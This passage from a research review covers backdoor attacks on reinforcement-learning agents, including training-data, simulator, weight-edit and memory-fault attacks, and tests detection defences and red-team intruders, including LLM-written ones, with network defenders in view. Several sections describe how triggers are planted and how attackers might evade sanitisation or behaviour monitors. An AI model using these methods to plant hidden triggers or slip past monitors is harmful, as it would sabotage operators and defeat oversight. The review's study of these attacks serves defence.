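| Waiter | 93.2% | 5.4% | 74.5% | 393 | 441 |

The comparison somewhat favors Daze, because its developers had to extend TrojDRL and SleeperNets to continuous actions themselves, and they suggest that better extensions might do better. On four Atari games with β = 0.3%, where no extension was needed, Daze reached 97.6% to 99.9% and SleeperNets 100%. The small gap is notable because Daze's attacker cannot see the rewards, while SleeperNets' attacker controls them.

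In Intersection, a wheeled TurtleBot must cross a junction without hitting another robot. In Waiter, a Fetch robot carries a ball to a table. The team trained both policies in simulators built to resemble the real rooms and ran them on the physical robots. When the trigger was in view, the TurtleBot accelerated and crashed, and the Fetch robot turned sharply and dropped the ball. The success rates in the table come from simulation. The hardware evidence consists of videos, plus speed measurements from two Intersection runs, so it shows that the backdoor can still work on a real robot but not how often it does.

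Rathbun and colleagues call Daze the first RL backdoor to work on robot hardware. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists a 2024 attack, TrojanRobot, that had already worked in the physical world, but it targeted the vision-language model the robot used to perceive its surroundings. The Daze result is useful for network defence because the victim moved the agent from simulator to robot without retraining it, and operators would move a network defender from simulator to live network in the same way.

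### A printed trigger and sensors out of reach

A real trigger reaches an agent along with many readings the attacker cannot control. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, using a TurtleBot3 that steers by a camera and a laser scanner. The attacker can place a printed patch on the floor in front of the camera but cannot affect the scanner. Because the scanner's readings change with the robot's position, the same patch appears with different readings each time.

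The researchers trained the robot on a family of patches instead of one. During training, a diffusion model (a type of image generator) produces varied patches, and the software also changes their size and brightness and covers parts of them. The trigger patch appears only in the 5% of steps that matter most to learning. The attacker then prints one patch from the family and lays it on the robot's route.

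| Attack, all with β = 5% | Robot reaches goal, no patch | Robot obeys patch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | – |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% |
| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% |
| Diffusion-guided attack | 89.1% | 83.5% |

SleeperNets' success rate fell from 100% in its own simulated tests to 21.3% on a real floor. Much of the new attack's advantage comes from its variety of patches, since its success rate was 43.4% with a single fixed patch. With a different training algorithm, the new attack succeeded 76.3% of the time and the best older attack 46.5%.

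The attack needs more access than Huang and colleagues describe. They assume an attacker who only adds triggers to a small part of the training data. But their procedure starts from a clean policy and adjusts its weights directly to favour the target movement on the chosen steps, which requires control of the training.

The same problem arises in networks. An intruder can raise alerts only on the few machines it holds or can reach, while every other machine's readings depend on users, other infections and the defender's earlier actions. The CAGE-2 backdoor avoided the problem by using a separate value that was always clear. A backdoor triggered by real alerts would have to work whatever the other machines' readings were, and the robot results suggest that a poisoner would have to vary both those readings and the trigger during training.

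### Software, weights and memory

Three attacks from one research group leave the victim's task and main training code alone. Vyas and colleagues attacked two stages of the supply chain, and a third attack appears in Vyas's thesis:

- TrojanentRL enters through a software component, the buffer that holds recent experience during training. The trained agent has a backdoor.
- InfrectroRL changes the stored weights after training and before deployment, without any training data. An honestly trained agent acquires a backdoor.
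- InfRLhammer changes weights in the computer's memory while the agent is in use, through induced hardware faults. It works on an agent whose training and file were both clean, though so far only in simulated faults.

In tests on Atari games, all three attacks kept the agents' ordinary scores high. Trigger size and the choice of target action had little effect on the damage done by the two attacks on weights.

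### What carries over to a network defender

Poisoning rates in games are tiny partly because training is very long. Kiourti and colleagues altered 20,000 steps out of 80 million, while the successful CAGE-2 attack altered 50,000 out of 5 million. The CAGE-2 attack therefore altered a share 40 times as large, but only 2.5 times as many steps. At BadRL's rate of 0.003%, a defender trained for 5 million steps would see the trigger 150 times. The number of altered steps is probably more useful than the share for estimating what an attack on a network defender would need.

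The defender's long list of actions is the largest obstacle for attacks that work through rewards or punishments, because the agent must first try the target action. Over 50,000 triggered steps, an untrained Breakout agent, which has four actions, would choose a given action about 12,500 times, while an untrained CAGE-2 defender, which has 145, would do so about 345 times. Daze addresses this problem for robots by shortening the punishment as the agent's movement gets closer to the target. Actions such as "restore host 4" and "wait" have no such distance between them, so the length of the punishment would not help a defender that guessed wrong find the target action.

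Daze's punishment might also be too mild in CAGE-2. Random forces make a robot fall over, but 132 of the 145 actions in CAGE-2 carry no direct penalty. In sixteen random steps, the longest punishment possible in the first three robot tasks, the agent would lose an average of about 1.4 points through needless restorations. The loss would be much larger during an intrusion, when the agent can lose a server in sixteen random steps. A poisoner would therefore do better to show the trigger during an intrusion, which the simulator's developer can arrange.

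CAGE-2's 52-bit observation helps the attacker because a trigger made of bits would look the same in the simulator and on the network, whereas a patch on a floor looks different as the lighting and viewing angle change. But overwriting any of those bits would hide something about a host. The red patch in Car Racing avoids this problem because it covers 9 of 9,216 pixels, none of which the policy needs.

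These obstacles matter little to a supplier who delivers the finished defender. In Wang and colleagues' work, the developer wrote the unwanted behaviour directly and trained a network to copy it, so the agent never had to discover that behaviour or learn to prefer it. An attacker who edits the weights also skips this learning. If the results from games and robots apply to network defence at all, they should apply most readily to defenders that an operator buys or downloads complete, and least readily to those it trains in-house with clipped rewards.

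That ranking is a prediction, since researchers have tried none of these supply-chain attacks on a network defender. Vyas's thesis opens with a review of autonomous network defence but does not apply its work to that field, which Vyas lists as a limitation and leaves to future work.

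## Tests of methods for detecting and removing backdoors

An operator who buys a finished defender cannot use the inversion defence or check the range of its rewards, because both require training data that only the supplier has. The operator can run the policy, record what it does and, if the supplier hands over the weights, inspect the neural network. Researchers have built several defences that use only this access and tested them on Atari games, simulated robots and a mobile-network simulator. There seems to be no published test of any of them on an agent that defends a computer network against an intruder.

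### Cleaning the observations

In 2022, Bharti and colleagues proposed leaving the suspect policy alone and cleaning what it sees. Later papers call this state sanitisation. In the steps that Vyas's thesis sets out, the operator

1. runs the policy in an environment without triggers and records the observations;
2. finds the directions in which those observations vary most, which together form the "safe" subspace;
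3. projects every later observation onto that subspace before the policy receives it, which removes anything outside it.

Suppose two sensors watch the same machine and always agree in the recorded data. Every recorded pair is (0, 0) or (1, 1), and the safe subspace is the line through those two points. If a trigger sets the sensors to (1, 0), the projection changes the pair to (0.5, 0.5), which removes the disagreement. A trigger that uses (1, 1) passes through unchanged.

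Bharti and colleagues prove that the method works if clean observations hardly vary outside the safe subspace, small changes in the input produce only small changes in the policy's choices, and the trigger lies wholly outside the safe subspace. The last condition depends on what the attacker chooses to do.

Vyas found that about 21,000 recorded observations were enough to restore a Breakout agent's score when the trigger was a white square in the corner of the screen. Later comparisons gave conflicting results about the side effects of sanitisation. In *Plan2Cleanse*, the sanitised agent scored 21.5 with or without the trigger, close to the 22.9 it scored before anyone tampered with its observations. In *BehaviorGuard*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that sanitisation cut the Breakout score by about half even when no trigger appeared. *Plan2Cleanse* stopped each game after 550 steps,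 which may have left less time for the damage to show.

Rathbun and colleagues tested sanitisation against Q-Incept in Q\*bert. With a simple patch as the trigger, one setting cut attack success to 18% and kept the agent's score high. But it did not fully remove the patch and left a large mark in the corner of the image. The researchers then let the attacker run the same procedure in advance and train the agent to respond to that mark. Once the agent is in use, the attacker shows it the original patch, which the defence converts into the trigger. No setting stopped this attack without ruining the agent's score.

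This method would cause further problems for a network defender. The defender's readings are often zeros and ones, so it would not have been trained on values like 0.5, which the projection can produce. Real intrusions are also rare, so the recorded data may lack some attack patterns. Those patterns would lie outside the safe subspace, as triggers do, and the projection would weaken evidence the defender needs.

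### Triggers made of ordinary readings

A filter that looks for unusual inputs cannot stop a trigger that looks normal. *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (2021) proposed such triggers and predicted that they would be harder to detect. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, define an in-distribution trigger as a set of conditions that fits the data the agent expects, rarely occurs naturally, and can be caused deliberately. On a network, simultaneous alerts on three particular hosts would qualify.

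The team planted a backdoor in a Breakout agent, with a single missing tile in the wall as the trigger. Missing tiles are common in Breakout, but ordinary play would not produce this one. Sanitisation did not restore the agent's score, however many observations the team recorded, and changing the size of the safe subspace made little difference. The computation also took several days, longer than training the agent.

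Vyas and colleagues looked for signs of the trigger inside the policy network. They used a version of MiniGrid, a simple grid world, in which an agent must get past a river of lava to reach a goal. Each episode contains a separate row of three lava squares. When that row lines up with the river to form a cross, which is the trigger, the backdoored agent walks into the lava. In 1,000 episodes without the trigger, the backdoored agent and an honest one each succeeded about 95% of the time.

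Their detector needs no examples of the trigger:

1. Run the agent through 10,000 episodes without triggers and record the activations of 64 neurons in the network.
2. For each neuron, note the range that covers nearly all of the recorded values, for instance from the 2nd to the 98th percentile.
3. In use, count the activations that fall outside their ranges, and raise an alarm when the count passes a threshold.

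With the 2nd and 98th percentiles, the detector caught 92% of the episodes that contained a trigger and raised a false alarm in 3% of the others. The best version had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.98, which summarises its performance over all thresholds. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered episode gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

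The team tried nine sets of ranges and 80 thresholds, and chose the best combination by testing on triggered episodes. An operator who has never seen the trigger can't do that. Most of the nine versions had an AUC above 0.95, so the choice of ranges may not matter much, but the operator must still pick a threshold. The results cover whole episodes, so they don't show whether the alarm came before the agent reached the lava. The team also did not test an attacker who trains the agent to keep its activations within the normal ranges.

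A 3% false alarm rate is also high when triggers are rare. If one episode in 10,000 contained a trigger, the detector would raise about 330 false alarms for each correct alarm.

Another approach is to train a classifier on many agents, some clean and some backdoored. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, and NIST ran the TrojAI challenge, which supplied 300 agents from a lava grid world, and Acharya and colleagues built a detector that did well on it. Vyas and colleagues consider this approach impractical for users who lack the resources to train so many agents. Training many agents is easier on CAGE-2, where a defender needs only about 5 million steps, but the classifier might learn to recognise only the kinds of backdoor that the operator thought to plant.

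### Finding the trigger and repairing the policy

Three other defences try to reconstruct the trigger and then retrain the agent to ignore it.

PolicyCleanse (2023) targets backdoors that an opponent's moves activate. It trains an opponent to minimize the victim's reward. If a sequence of the opponent's moves makes the victim's return fall abnormally far, PolicyCleanse treats that sequence as a trigger. It then retrains the victim on a mixture of ordinary episodes and episodes that contain the sequence.

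Plan2Cleanse reports how often this search succeeds within 1,000 episodes. In races between simulated two-legged robots, PolicyCleanse found a trigger in 60.9% of searches, while random moves found one in only 3%. With four-legged robots, the rates were 59.5% and 58.6%, so the learned opponent added almost nothing there.

BIRD, also from 2023, is for pretrained policies in general. According to Vyas's summary, it

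1. searches for a small, compact change to the observation that sharply raises the agent's estimate of its future reward;
2. applies that change in a clean environment and checks whether the agent's actual reward falls;
3. resets the neurons that respond most strongly to the change and retrains the agent, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

The first step assumes that poisoned rewards have taught the agent to associate the trigger with high returns. That holds for attacks that give a large fixed reward, but not for all attacks. In the one-decision task, SleeperNets makes the triggered decision worth 1 and Daze makes it worth about 8, while the ordinary decision is worth 9. The trigger would then lower the estimate, while the search looks for changes that raise it.

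SHINE (2024) collects episodes from an environment where triggers may be appearing, identifies the steps that contributed most to poor results, and then identifies the features of the observation that mattered most at those steps. It treats these features as the trigger and retrains the agent to perform well when they appear, while limiting any loss of performance when they don't. For an agent defending a network, the method would therefore work only after the backdoor had caused recorded failures, either in at least one successful attack or in a test that happened to include the trigger.

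Vyas tested BIRD and SHINE on backdoored Pong agents. A Pong score runs from −21 to 21. After an attack by TrojDRL, both defences restored the agent's score to about 20. After an attack by InfrectroRL, which plants the backdoor by editing stored weights, agents still scored about −20 with either defence. BIRD may have failed because InfrectroRL uses no poisoned rewards and so leaves no inflated estimate to find. That doesn't explain SHINE's failure, since SHINE doesn't use those estimates. InfrectroRL amplifies certain weights to force the target action, and retraining may change them too little to remove the backdoor.

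Results for SHINE are also mixed. The Plan2Cleanse team ran SHINE's official code and exchanged emails with its first author but could not reproduce the published Atari results. Yu and colleagues, however, report good results for SHINE in the same games.

All three repair methods retrain the agent, so repairing a network defender would also require a trustworthy simulator and training library. If the backdoor came from either of these, retraining could put it back.

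### Watching the agent at work

Three defences from 2026 leave the weights alone and monitor what the agent does.

BehaviorGuard compares the probabilities that the agent gives its actions with those from clean runs. At each step it calculates a drift score,

½ · Σ ((pₖ − μₖ) / σₖ)²,

where pₖ is the probability that the agent gives to action k, and μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of that probability in clean runs. In an invented example with two actions, the agent normally waits with probability 0.1 and isolates with probability 0.9, and both standard deviations are 0.1. If the probability of waiting rises to 0.2, the drift score is 1. If it rises to 0.9, the score is 64.

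BehaviorGuard begins to intervene when the score exceeds the 95th percentile of clean runs for five steps in a row. At each such step, with probability one half, it replaces the agent's action with the one the agent most often took at the same point in clean runs.

Yu and colleagues compared it with other defences against TrojDRL. The table gives average scores over 1,000 games and the time each method took.

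| Defence | Breakout, no trigger | Breakout, trigger | Space Invaders, no trigger | Space Invaders, trigger | Preparation | Playing 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 445 | 33 | 722 | 114 | – | 14 min |
| Sanitisation | 212 | 221 | 282 | 429 | 56 min | 77 min |
| BIRD | 478 | 404 | 626 | 653 | 80 min | 14 min |
| SHINE | 506 | 571 | 880 | 952 | 6.75 hours | 14 min |
| BehaviorGuard | 465 | 518 | 775 | 783 | 19 min | 16 min |

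The scores vary a good deal between games, with standard deviations of 75 to 160 in Breakout, so small differences mean little. BehaviorGuard had its clearest advantage against attacks that keep rewards within the normal range, such as Q-Incept, where it recovered all of the lost performance, compared with 72% for SHINE and 64% for BIRD. Yu and colleagues leave attackers who deliberately keep the drift small to future work.

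*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) models the agent's normal behaviour with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty for each prediction. It trains the model on observations and actions recorded from 20,000 episodes of the suspect agent in a clean environment. The model's uncertainty rises as behaviour departs from those records, so high uncertainty at a step counts as evidence of a backdoor. The model needs whole episodes as input, but in live use the current episode is unfinished. PolicyGuard therefore completes it with the later parts of recorded episodes, scores each completed version, and averages the middle half of the scores.

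PolicyGuard had an average AUC of 0.856 against visual triggers across three Atari games, and 0.859 against triggers in an opponent's behaviour across four contests between robots. The tests also included backdoors written directly into the program, as an if-statement that hands control to a second, harmful policy when the trigger appears. Several older methods, including PolicyCleanse, did no better than guessing on these, because they search for triggers by following gradual changes in a learned network's output, and an if-statement produces no such changes. PolicyGuard's AUC on them was about 0.87. Such backdoors matter for a defender that comes as a finished program, because the supplier could insert one this way.

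In tests against the Q-Incept attack, PolicyGuard detected 75% of triggered steps in Pong and 80% in Breakout, and wrongly flagged about 10% of clean steps. At that rate, it would raise about 144 false alarms a day when monitoring a network defender that acted once a minute.

PolicyGuard is the only one of the three that its developers tested against an attacker who knew the method. In two of the robot contests, the attacker designed harmful actions by adding noise to the victim's normal ones until the model's uncertainty matched its usual level. The victim then failed to learn the backdoor unless the attacker poisoned more than 40% of the training data. Above that level, the victim also played worse without the trigger, and its uncertainty rose well above normal. This is encouraging, but Guo and Huang tried only one attack strategy. They also tested it in tasks where harm comes from unusual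 movements, whereas a network defender can do harm by waiting, one of its most ordinary actions.

Plan2Cleanse searches for backdoor triggers before an agent is deployed and guards against them afterwards. It searches with Monte Carlo tree search, simulating many sequences of moves and concentrating on those that make the agent lose reward. After deployment, the agent runs normally until an opponent's move comes close to a trigger the search found. Plan2Cleanse then simulates alternatives to the agent's next action a few steps ahead and takes the best one. It doesn't need access to the agent's weights.

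Of the tests of these methods, the mobile-network test is the closest to network defence. The team ran 500 searches of up to 1,000 episodes each and sorted the backdoored policies by how reliably the trigger worked.

| How often the trigger works | Plan2Cleanse finds a trigger | PolicyCleanse finds a trigger | Random moves find a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost always | 93.6% | 94.9% | 1.3% |
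| Sometimes | 90.6% | 48.4% | 2.0% |
| Rarely | 73.5% | 12.1% | 1.5% |

With the guard running, users' data rates under attack stayed above 11.5 GB/s, compared with 12.1 GB/s for an honest policy. The search found nothing in honest policies. In races between two-legged robots, the guard raised the victim's win rate under attack from 34.7% to 53.3%, while PolicyCleanse raised it to 39.7%. In races between four-legged robots, PolicyCleanse did better, with a win rate of 40.3% against the guard's 31.3%.

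The team acknowledges that the search can miss rare triggers, and did not test it against triggers designed to evade it. An attacker might evade the search with a backdoor that barely reduces the agent's reward at first, because the search is guided by drops in reward. The detour in the earlier routing example, which adds a millisecond of delay, would be hard to find this way. The team responds that the operator can define the reward to penalize any outcome it wants to prevent, but this requires the operator to think of those outcomes.

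### What a network defender would need

Sanitisation, BIRD, the activation detector, BehaviorGuard and PolicyGuard all rely on clean reference data. BehaviorGuard's usefulness depends on which agent produces that data. If an honestly trained agent produces it, the operator could deploy that agent instead. That agent would also be a poor standard for judging another, since the two honest defenders in Han and colleagues' 32-machine network agreed on only half of their isolations. If the suspect agent produces the data, the baseline will include any drift that the backdoor causes without a trigger.

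PolicyGuard avoids this problem by modelling the suspect agent itself, but it needs a lot of data. In CAGE-2, 20,000 episodes of 100 steps would be 2 million steps. A simulator can produce these easily, but a live defender acting once a minute would take almost four years. If the model were trained on simulated data and then used on a real network, with different machines and different false alerts, its uncertainty might be high for nearly everything. Guo and Huang found that detection stayed good when they added small random errors to the observations but fell sharply when the errors were larger. Yu and colleagues expect BehaviorGuard to need recalibration when conditions change.

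Clean reference data should contain no triggers, but it must contain intrusions. A defender spends most of its time on a quiet network, so data from ordinary operation would mostly show it waiting. A defender without a backdoor would then look abnormal when it responded to its first real intrusion, and BehaviorGuard would raise an alarm and might override it.

BehaviorGuard's override would work badly on a network. It chooses the reference action by the step number, which may be good enough in Atari games that begin in much the same way each time, but on a network the right action at a given step depends on where the intruder is. The five-step delay is also too long for CAGE-2, where four idle steps can be enough for a disruption.

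Computing time is a smaller obstacle. Plan2Cleanse took 26 milliseconds on average to choose a replacement action in the mobile-network simulator, where it simulated 50 alternatives one step ahead. For the walking robots, it simulated about 2,000 steps per decision. A network-defense agent can probably wait a second or two before isolating a machine while a fast simulator runs this kind of search.

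The simulator is harder to supply. Planning starts from the network's current state, but a defender sees only alerts and does not know which machines the intruder controls. The planner would have to guess the state or repeat its simulations for several possible states. It would also need a model of what the intruder will do next. Plan2Cleanse argues that short simulations tolerate moderate errors because they only need to rank the alternatives. But if a dishonest developer supplied the simulator, as in the Daze attack, the developer could also influence the ranking.

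Searching for triggers in advance is feasible on a small network if the operator knows what form they take. CAGE-2 has 13 hosts, so if a trigger consists of simultaneous alerts on three of them, there are 286 combinations, and an operator could try them all. An operator who couldn't guess the form would have to search every possible 52-bit observation, more than four quadrillion patterns. Even when the form is known, a network of 1,000 machines has about 166 million combinations of three. A guided search could also find sequences that defeat a defender with no backdoor, because the defenders tested in *Trident* failed against unfamiliar intruders without having one. These sequences would be useful to the operator, but they wouldn't show that anyone had tampered with the agent.

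### Fixed rules, checked software and human approval

Simpler safeguards, such as fixed rules that can override the agent, do not depend on recognising a backdoor. Alshiekh and colleagues called this approach shielding in 2018, and Yu and colleagues cite it as a model for BehaviorGuard's override. There seems to be no published test of such rules on a backdoored network defender, so the case for them is based on reasoning about the attacks.

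Rules that forbid actions would limit some kinds of damage. An operator could bar the defender from isolating the critical server, cap the number of isolations per hour, or refuse to migrate a service to any machine with a recent alert. The approved-action list in *PocketAgents* is one such rule. These rules would not stop the backdoor that Rathbun and colleagues planted in CAGE-2, because its target action was to do nothing.

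Stopping that one requires a rule that forces an action. For example, the software could restore any server that has shown signs of compromise for two steps in a row while the defender has done nothing about it. With sensors that catch 90% of compromises at each step, this rule would trigger at the first opportunity 81% of the time, early enough to interrupt the four-step route to the operational server. If each of the four servers independently raised a false alert in 3% of steps, the rule would restore a healthy server about once every three 100-step episodes. Each unnecessary restoration would lose one point, compared with ten for a single disruption.

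Forced rules could do more harm on a real network, where needless restorations or isolations interrupt people's work. An intruder who learned the rule could also raise alerts on healthy machines until the software isolated them. An operator could reduce that risk by forcing isolation only for the most reliable alerts. Forced rules would work against a trigger made of real alerts, but they rely on the same sensors as the defender, so an intruder who can hide an infection from the defender can also hide it from the rule.

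Checks on software and files address particular routes of attack:

- *Isolating the training machine* protects against SleeperNets and Q-Incept, which must read and change the agent's records during training. Rathbun and colleagues recommend this step, and call no existing defence immediately applicable to attacks like Q-Incept. Isolation does not keep out a corrupted component that the operator installs, such as the altered experience buffer in TrojanentRL.
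- *Checking components against trusted copies* could catch that buffer, provided that the trusted copy is sound. It would not catch Daze if the simulator's own developer wrote the attack into the official version.
- *Comparing the weights file with a fingerprint published by the supplier* would reveal an edit like InfrectroRL's if someone made it after publication. It shows that the file is the one the supplier released, but not that the supplier trained it honestly. Nor would a single check at installation detect InfRLhammer, which changes the weights in memory while the agent runs.

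An operator can avoid a dishonest supplier by training the defender in-house with inspected code, but must then obtain or build a realistic simulator. No experiment appears to have measured how much any of these checks reduces the risk to an RL agent.

Human approval is the remaining safeguard. Vyas and colleagues suggest that an alarm from their activation detector could hand control to a person, but they did not test this. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors*, a Bentham's Gaze blog post about the work, gives the example of a car that returns control to its driver. On a network, an analyst could approve each isolation or migration before it happens, which would stop a defender from cutting off healthy machines or moving a service towards the intruder. If the defender waits instead of acting, the analyst has nothing to approve, so the system would have to ask for a decision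 whenever the defender leaves an alert unanswered. The analyst would then have to reply within the few moves that the intruder needs to reach the server.

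## Red-team tests of defenders that were never poisoned

A backdoor makes a defender more dangerous only if the defender would otherwise have stopped the attack. The experiments so far mostly compared poisoned and clean defenders against scripted intruders, often the same scripts the defenders had trained on. CAGE-2, for example, offers three intruders, according to *Beyond CAGE*. One knows the network and heads straight for the operational server, one explores each subnet before moving on, and one does nothing. Several teams have now run red-team tests, in which researchers play the attacker to find weaknesses, and unpoisoned defenders did badly against intruders designed to beat them.

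### Misleading a defender with ordinary moves

The most direct way to mislead a trained agent is to change what it observes. Researchers have attacked many RL agents this way, often using the agent's own weights to calculate which small change to the input will most disturb its choice of action. Meijer (2024), in *The Art of Digital Deception*, a master's thesis at the University of Edinburgh, considers it too generous to assume that an intruder can change observations directly, because a network defender's observations come from logs and traffic records that an intruder normally cannot edit. An intruder can still affect what the defender observes through its own actions.

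The idea of an adversarial policy, an agent trained to exploit a fixed opponent's weaknesses, comes from games. Gleave and colleagues trained such agents in simulated contests between two robots. The agents often won with movements that looked random and uncoordinated, because these movements gave the opponent observations that it handled badly. Another team later trained an agent that consistently beat a state-of-the-art Go program without learning to play Go well. The Go result shows that playing very well on average does not protect an agent against an opponent trained to find its weaknesses.

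Meijer applied the idea to CAGE-2. Meijer trained a defender with PPO, froze it, and then trained an intruder for 600,000 steps on a network with a passive defender. This intruder could not get past the first subnet against the trained defender, probably because it had never encountered decoys. Meijer then trained it against the frozen defender for another 2 million steps. The table gives results over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

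| Intruder | Defender's average score | Episodes in which the intruder fully controlled the operational server | Episodes in which it disrupted the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0.0 | 0% | 0% |
| Explores the network | −27.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Knows the network | −23.4 | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Trained against this defender | −119.3 | 99.7% | 40.6% |

The trained intruder nearly always took the server, but the defender often restored it just before the intruder could disrupt it. In 150-step episodes, the intruder disrupted the server about half the time.

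One of the intruder's tricks for keeping an enterprise server was to divert the defender by retaking full control of a user machine. The defender responded to the user machine, which gave the intruder an extra step on the server. The alerts were genuine, so better protection of the sensors would not have helped. About 7% of the intruder's actions were invalid. The experiment covers only one defender, which Meijer trained, so it shows that such a weakness can exist but not how common it is.

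### Intruders written by a language model

In *Trident*, Masukawa and colleagues attacked four defending teams in CAGE 4 and a single defender in CyberWheel, another simulator. In CAGE 4, five cooperating agents protect a segmented military network for 500 steps, and the machines and their vulnerabilities change between episodes. The CyberWheel network has 15 machines, and an episode lasts 100 steps.

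Trident trains its intruder in a loop:

1. A program and a language model condense the log of an earlier intrusion into a short summary.
2. A second language model, the planner, reads the summary and writes a strategy.
3. A third model turns the strategy into Python code.
4. The code controls the intruder in a simulation against the frozen defender, and a formula scores the resulting log. Scans, captured machines and disrupted services earn points, while failed and invalid actions lose them.
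5. The training algorithm adjusts the planner towards strategies that scored better than others in the same group of eight.

Only the planner learns. It is a small model with 7 billion parameters, and the team trained a separate one for each defender. In CAGE 4, the generated code changes how the stock intruder picks its next machine and action and how it processes its observations, but adds no new kinds of action.

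The team also trained an ordinary RL intruder with PPO for 4 million steps against each defender. The table gives the defenders' average returns.

| Defender | Stock intruder | PPO intruder | Trident's intruder | Loss under Trident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE 4: graph-based | −202 | −311 | −2,084 | 930% |
| CAGE 4: hierarchical (H-MARL3) | −133 | −272 | −850 | 541% |
| CAGE 4: hierarchical (H-MARL4) | −941 | −315 | −2,242 | 138% |
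| CAGE 4: independent learners | −171 | −262 | −1,717 | 903% |
| CyberWheel: PPO | 4,575 | −66 | 36 | 99% |

The average loss across the four CAGE 4 teams was 628%. The same planner without training caused an average loss of 183%, so training against the defender accounts for most of the loss. The PPO intruder was also trained against the defender, but it did much less damage in CAGE 4, and against H-MARL4 it did less than the stock script. In CyberWheel it did slightly more damage than Trident, so a language model was not necessary there.

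### What a 628% loss means

Each percentage is the number of points lost divided by the defender's original loss. For the graph-based team, that is

(2,084 − 202) / 202 ≈ 930%.

A perfect CAGE 4 score is 0, so dividing the points lost by the original score can give a large percentage for a defender that started close to perfect. H-MARL3 lost 717 points (541%), and H-MARL4 lost 1,301 points (138%). By percentage, H-MARL3 looks about four times as fragile, although it lost far fewer points and still finished with the better score.

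CAGE 4 deducts points from the defenders when simulated users cannot do their work or reach a service, and for each successful disruption. A single captured machine can therefore lead to repeated deductions, so a loss of 628% does not show what share of the network the intruder held.

A better comparison is a team that does nothing, which scored −6,593 against the stock intruder in tests by Rice and colleagues. Trident's intruders lowered the four teams' scores by 11% to 29% of the gap between their ordinary scores and that level. The true shares are probably smaller, because a team that did nothing would presumably lose even more to Trident's intruder. The damage is serious, but the defenders still did much better than no defence.

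The CyberWheel figure needs a different explanation because that defender starts with a positive score and earns points when the intruder attacks a decoy. During development, Trident's intruder collected points for "disrupting" decoys while the defender collected points for luring it there, so both scores rose together. Masukawa and colleagues added a penalty for attacking decoys, and the intruder learned to abandon a machine after repeated failures. Much of the 99% loss may therefore be decoy points that the defender no longer earned. An intruder that attacked nothing would presumably also have lowered the score, so the figure does not show how much more damage the real servers took.

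### A hand-written intruder

Some of this damage requires no machine learning. For their audit of CAGE 4, Rice and colleagues wrote an intruder called Wrecker by changing the stock intruder's settings by hand, in the same format that Trident's planner uses. They ran no search and used no language model. Wrecker

- tries to exploit a scanned machine 80% of the time instead of 50%;
- tries to gain full control of a machine it has partly captured 90% of the time instead of 50%;
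- spends 5% of its turns on a fully captured machine looking for other machines, instead of 50%, and uses the rest to disrupt or degrade services;
- puts 64% of the weight in its choice of next machine on those it already fully controls, whereas the stock intruder chooses at random.

The first three figures apply where the intruder has not yet explored the machine's subnet.

The audit tested Wrecker on the two CAGE 4 defenders that other researchers most often use for comparison. KEEP, a graph-based defender, fell from a score of −187 to −1,116. H-MARL Expert, in which a fixed rule decides whether each agent investigates or restores machines, fell from −136 to −843. Both lost about six times as much as before. H-MARL Expert appears to be the defender that Masukawa and colleagues call H-MARL3, which Trident's intruder drove to −850. Wrecker, which relies on a few hand-picked numbers, did about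 as much damage to it as Trident's intruder, a language model trained for the purpose. Trident did far more damage to the graph-based defender, though the Trident team had retrained that defender itself.

Most of Wrecker's effect on KEEP comes from returning to machines it already controls. When Wrecker used only the new action probabilities and chose machines at random, KEEP scored −317. As the weight on captured machines rose to 16%, 32% and 48%, the score fell to −539, −773 and −928. The tactic is simple, and a defender trained against more persistent intruders might have learned to counter it.

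Most other changes to the script made the intruder weaker. Rice and colleagues ran eight more scripted intruders from the Trident project against KEEP, and KEEP lost fewer points to seven of them than to the stock intruder. An operator who tested KEEP only against those eight would have found nothing alarming.

The audit's figures suggest that a defender could do well against Wrecker. A simple rule that sees the true state of the network and restores captured machines would lose about 275 points to Wrecker, roughly a quarter of KEEP's loss. No real defender has complete information, so some of the gap comes from missing evidence rather than poor decisions.

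Shaikh, Bastian and Shah (2026) also attacked H-MARL Expert in *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration, Automation*. Their intruder uses a language model to set a goal every 20 steps, or when an action fails, and an RL controller to choose each action. The best version of this intruder captured at least one machine in all 200 test episodes. The best language model working alone did so in 30% of episodes. The RL controller alone never did, because it got stuck repeating one kind of scan. The team had designed the controller's rewards for the combined intruder and did not adjust them for RL alone.

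Capturing one machine in 500 steps is an easy criterion to meet. In the audit, the stock intruder was present on an average of 18.9% of the machines that KEEP was protecting, so it would probably meet the criterion in nearly every episode too. Shaikh and colleagues report neither the stock intruder's rate nor the defender's returns, so their results compare ways of building an intruder but give little indication of how far the defender's performance fell. A later evaluation from the same group, *No One Architecture Fits All* (2026), also reports how often the intruder disrupted services.

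### Training against better intruders

The natural remedy is to train defenders against intruders that learn. *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense* (2024) extends Yawning Titan so that intruders and defenders can both learn. Defenders trained against learning intruders also did well against scripted ones they had never faced. Meijer's defender held off scripted intruders, but its success did not carry over as easily to learning ones. However, defenders prepared for a worst-case intruder learned worse policies. An operator who assumes that every intruder knows everything about the network may get a defender that handles ordinary intruders less well.

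Several groups look for defences that leave an intruder little to gain by adapting. They measure exploitability, the extra reward an intruder gets by switching from its current tactics to the best it can find against a given defender. A value of zero or below means the search found no better tactics. In *AI vs. AI*, a poster from the British engineering firm Frazer-Nash, Miles describes a BAE Systems method that trains successive generations of intruders and defenders, records how each defender fares against each intruder, and calculates how often to use each defender.

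Mixing defenders helps because an intruder can no longer prepare for just one. Suppose one defender loses 10 points to a stealthy intruder and 50 to a fast one, while another loses 50 to the stealthy intruder and 10 to the fast one. An intruder that knows which defender it faces can always cause a loss of 50. If the operator tosses a coin to choose the defender, the expected loss is 30 whichever tactic the intruder uses.

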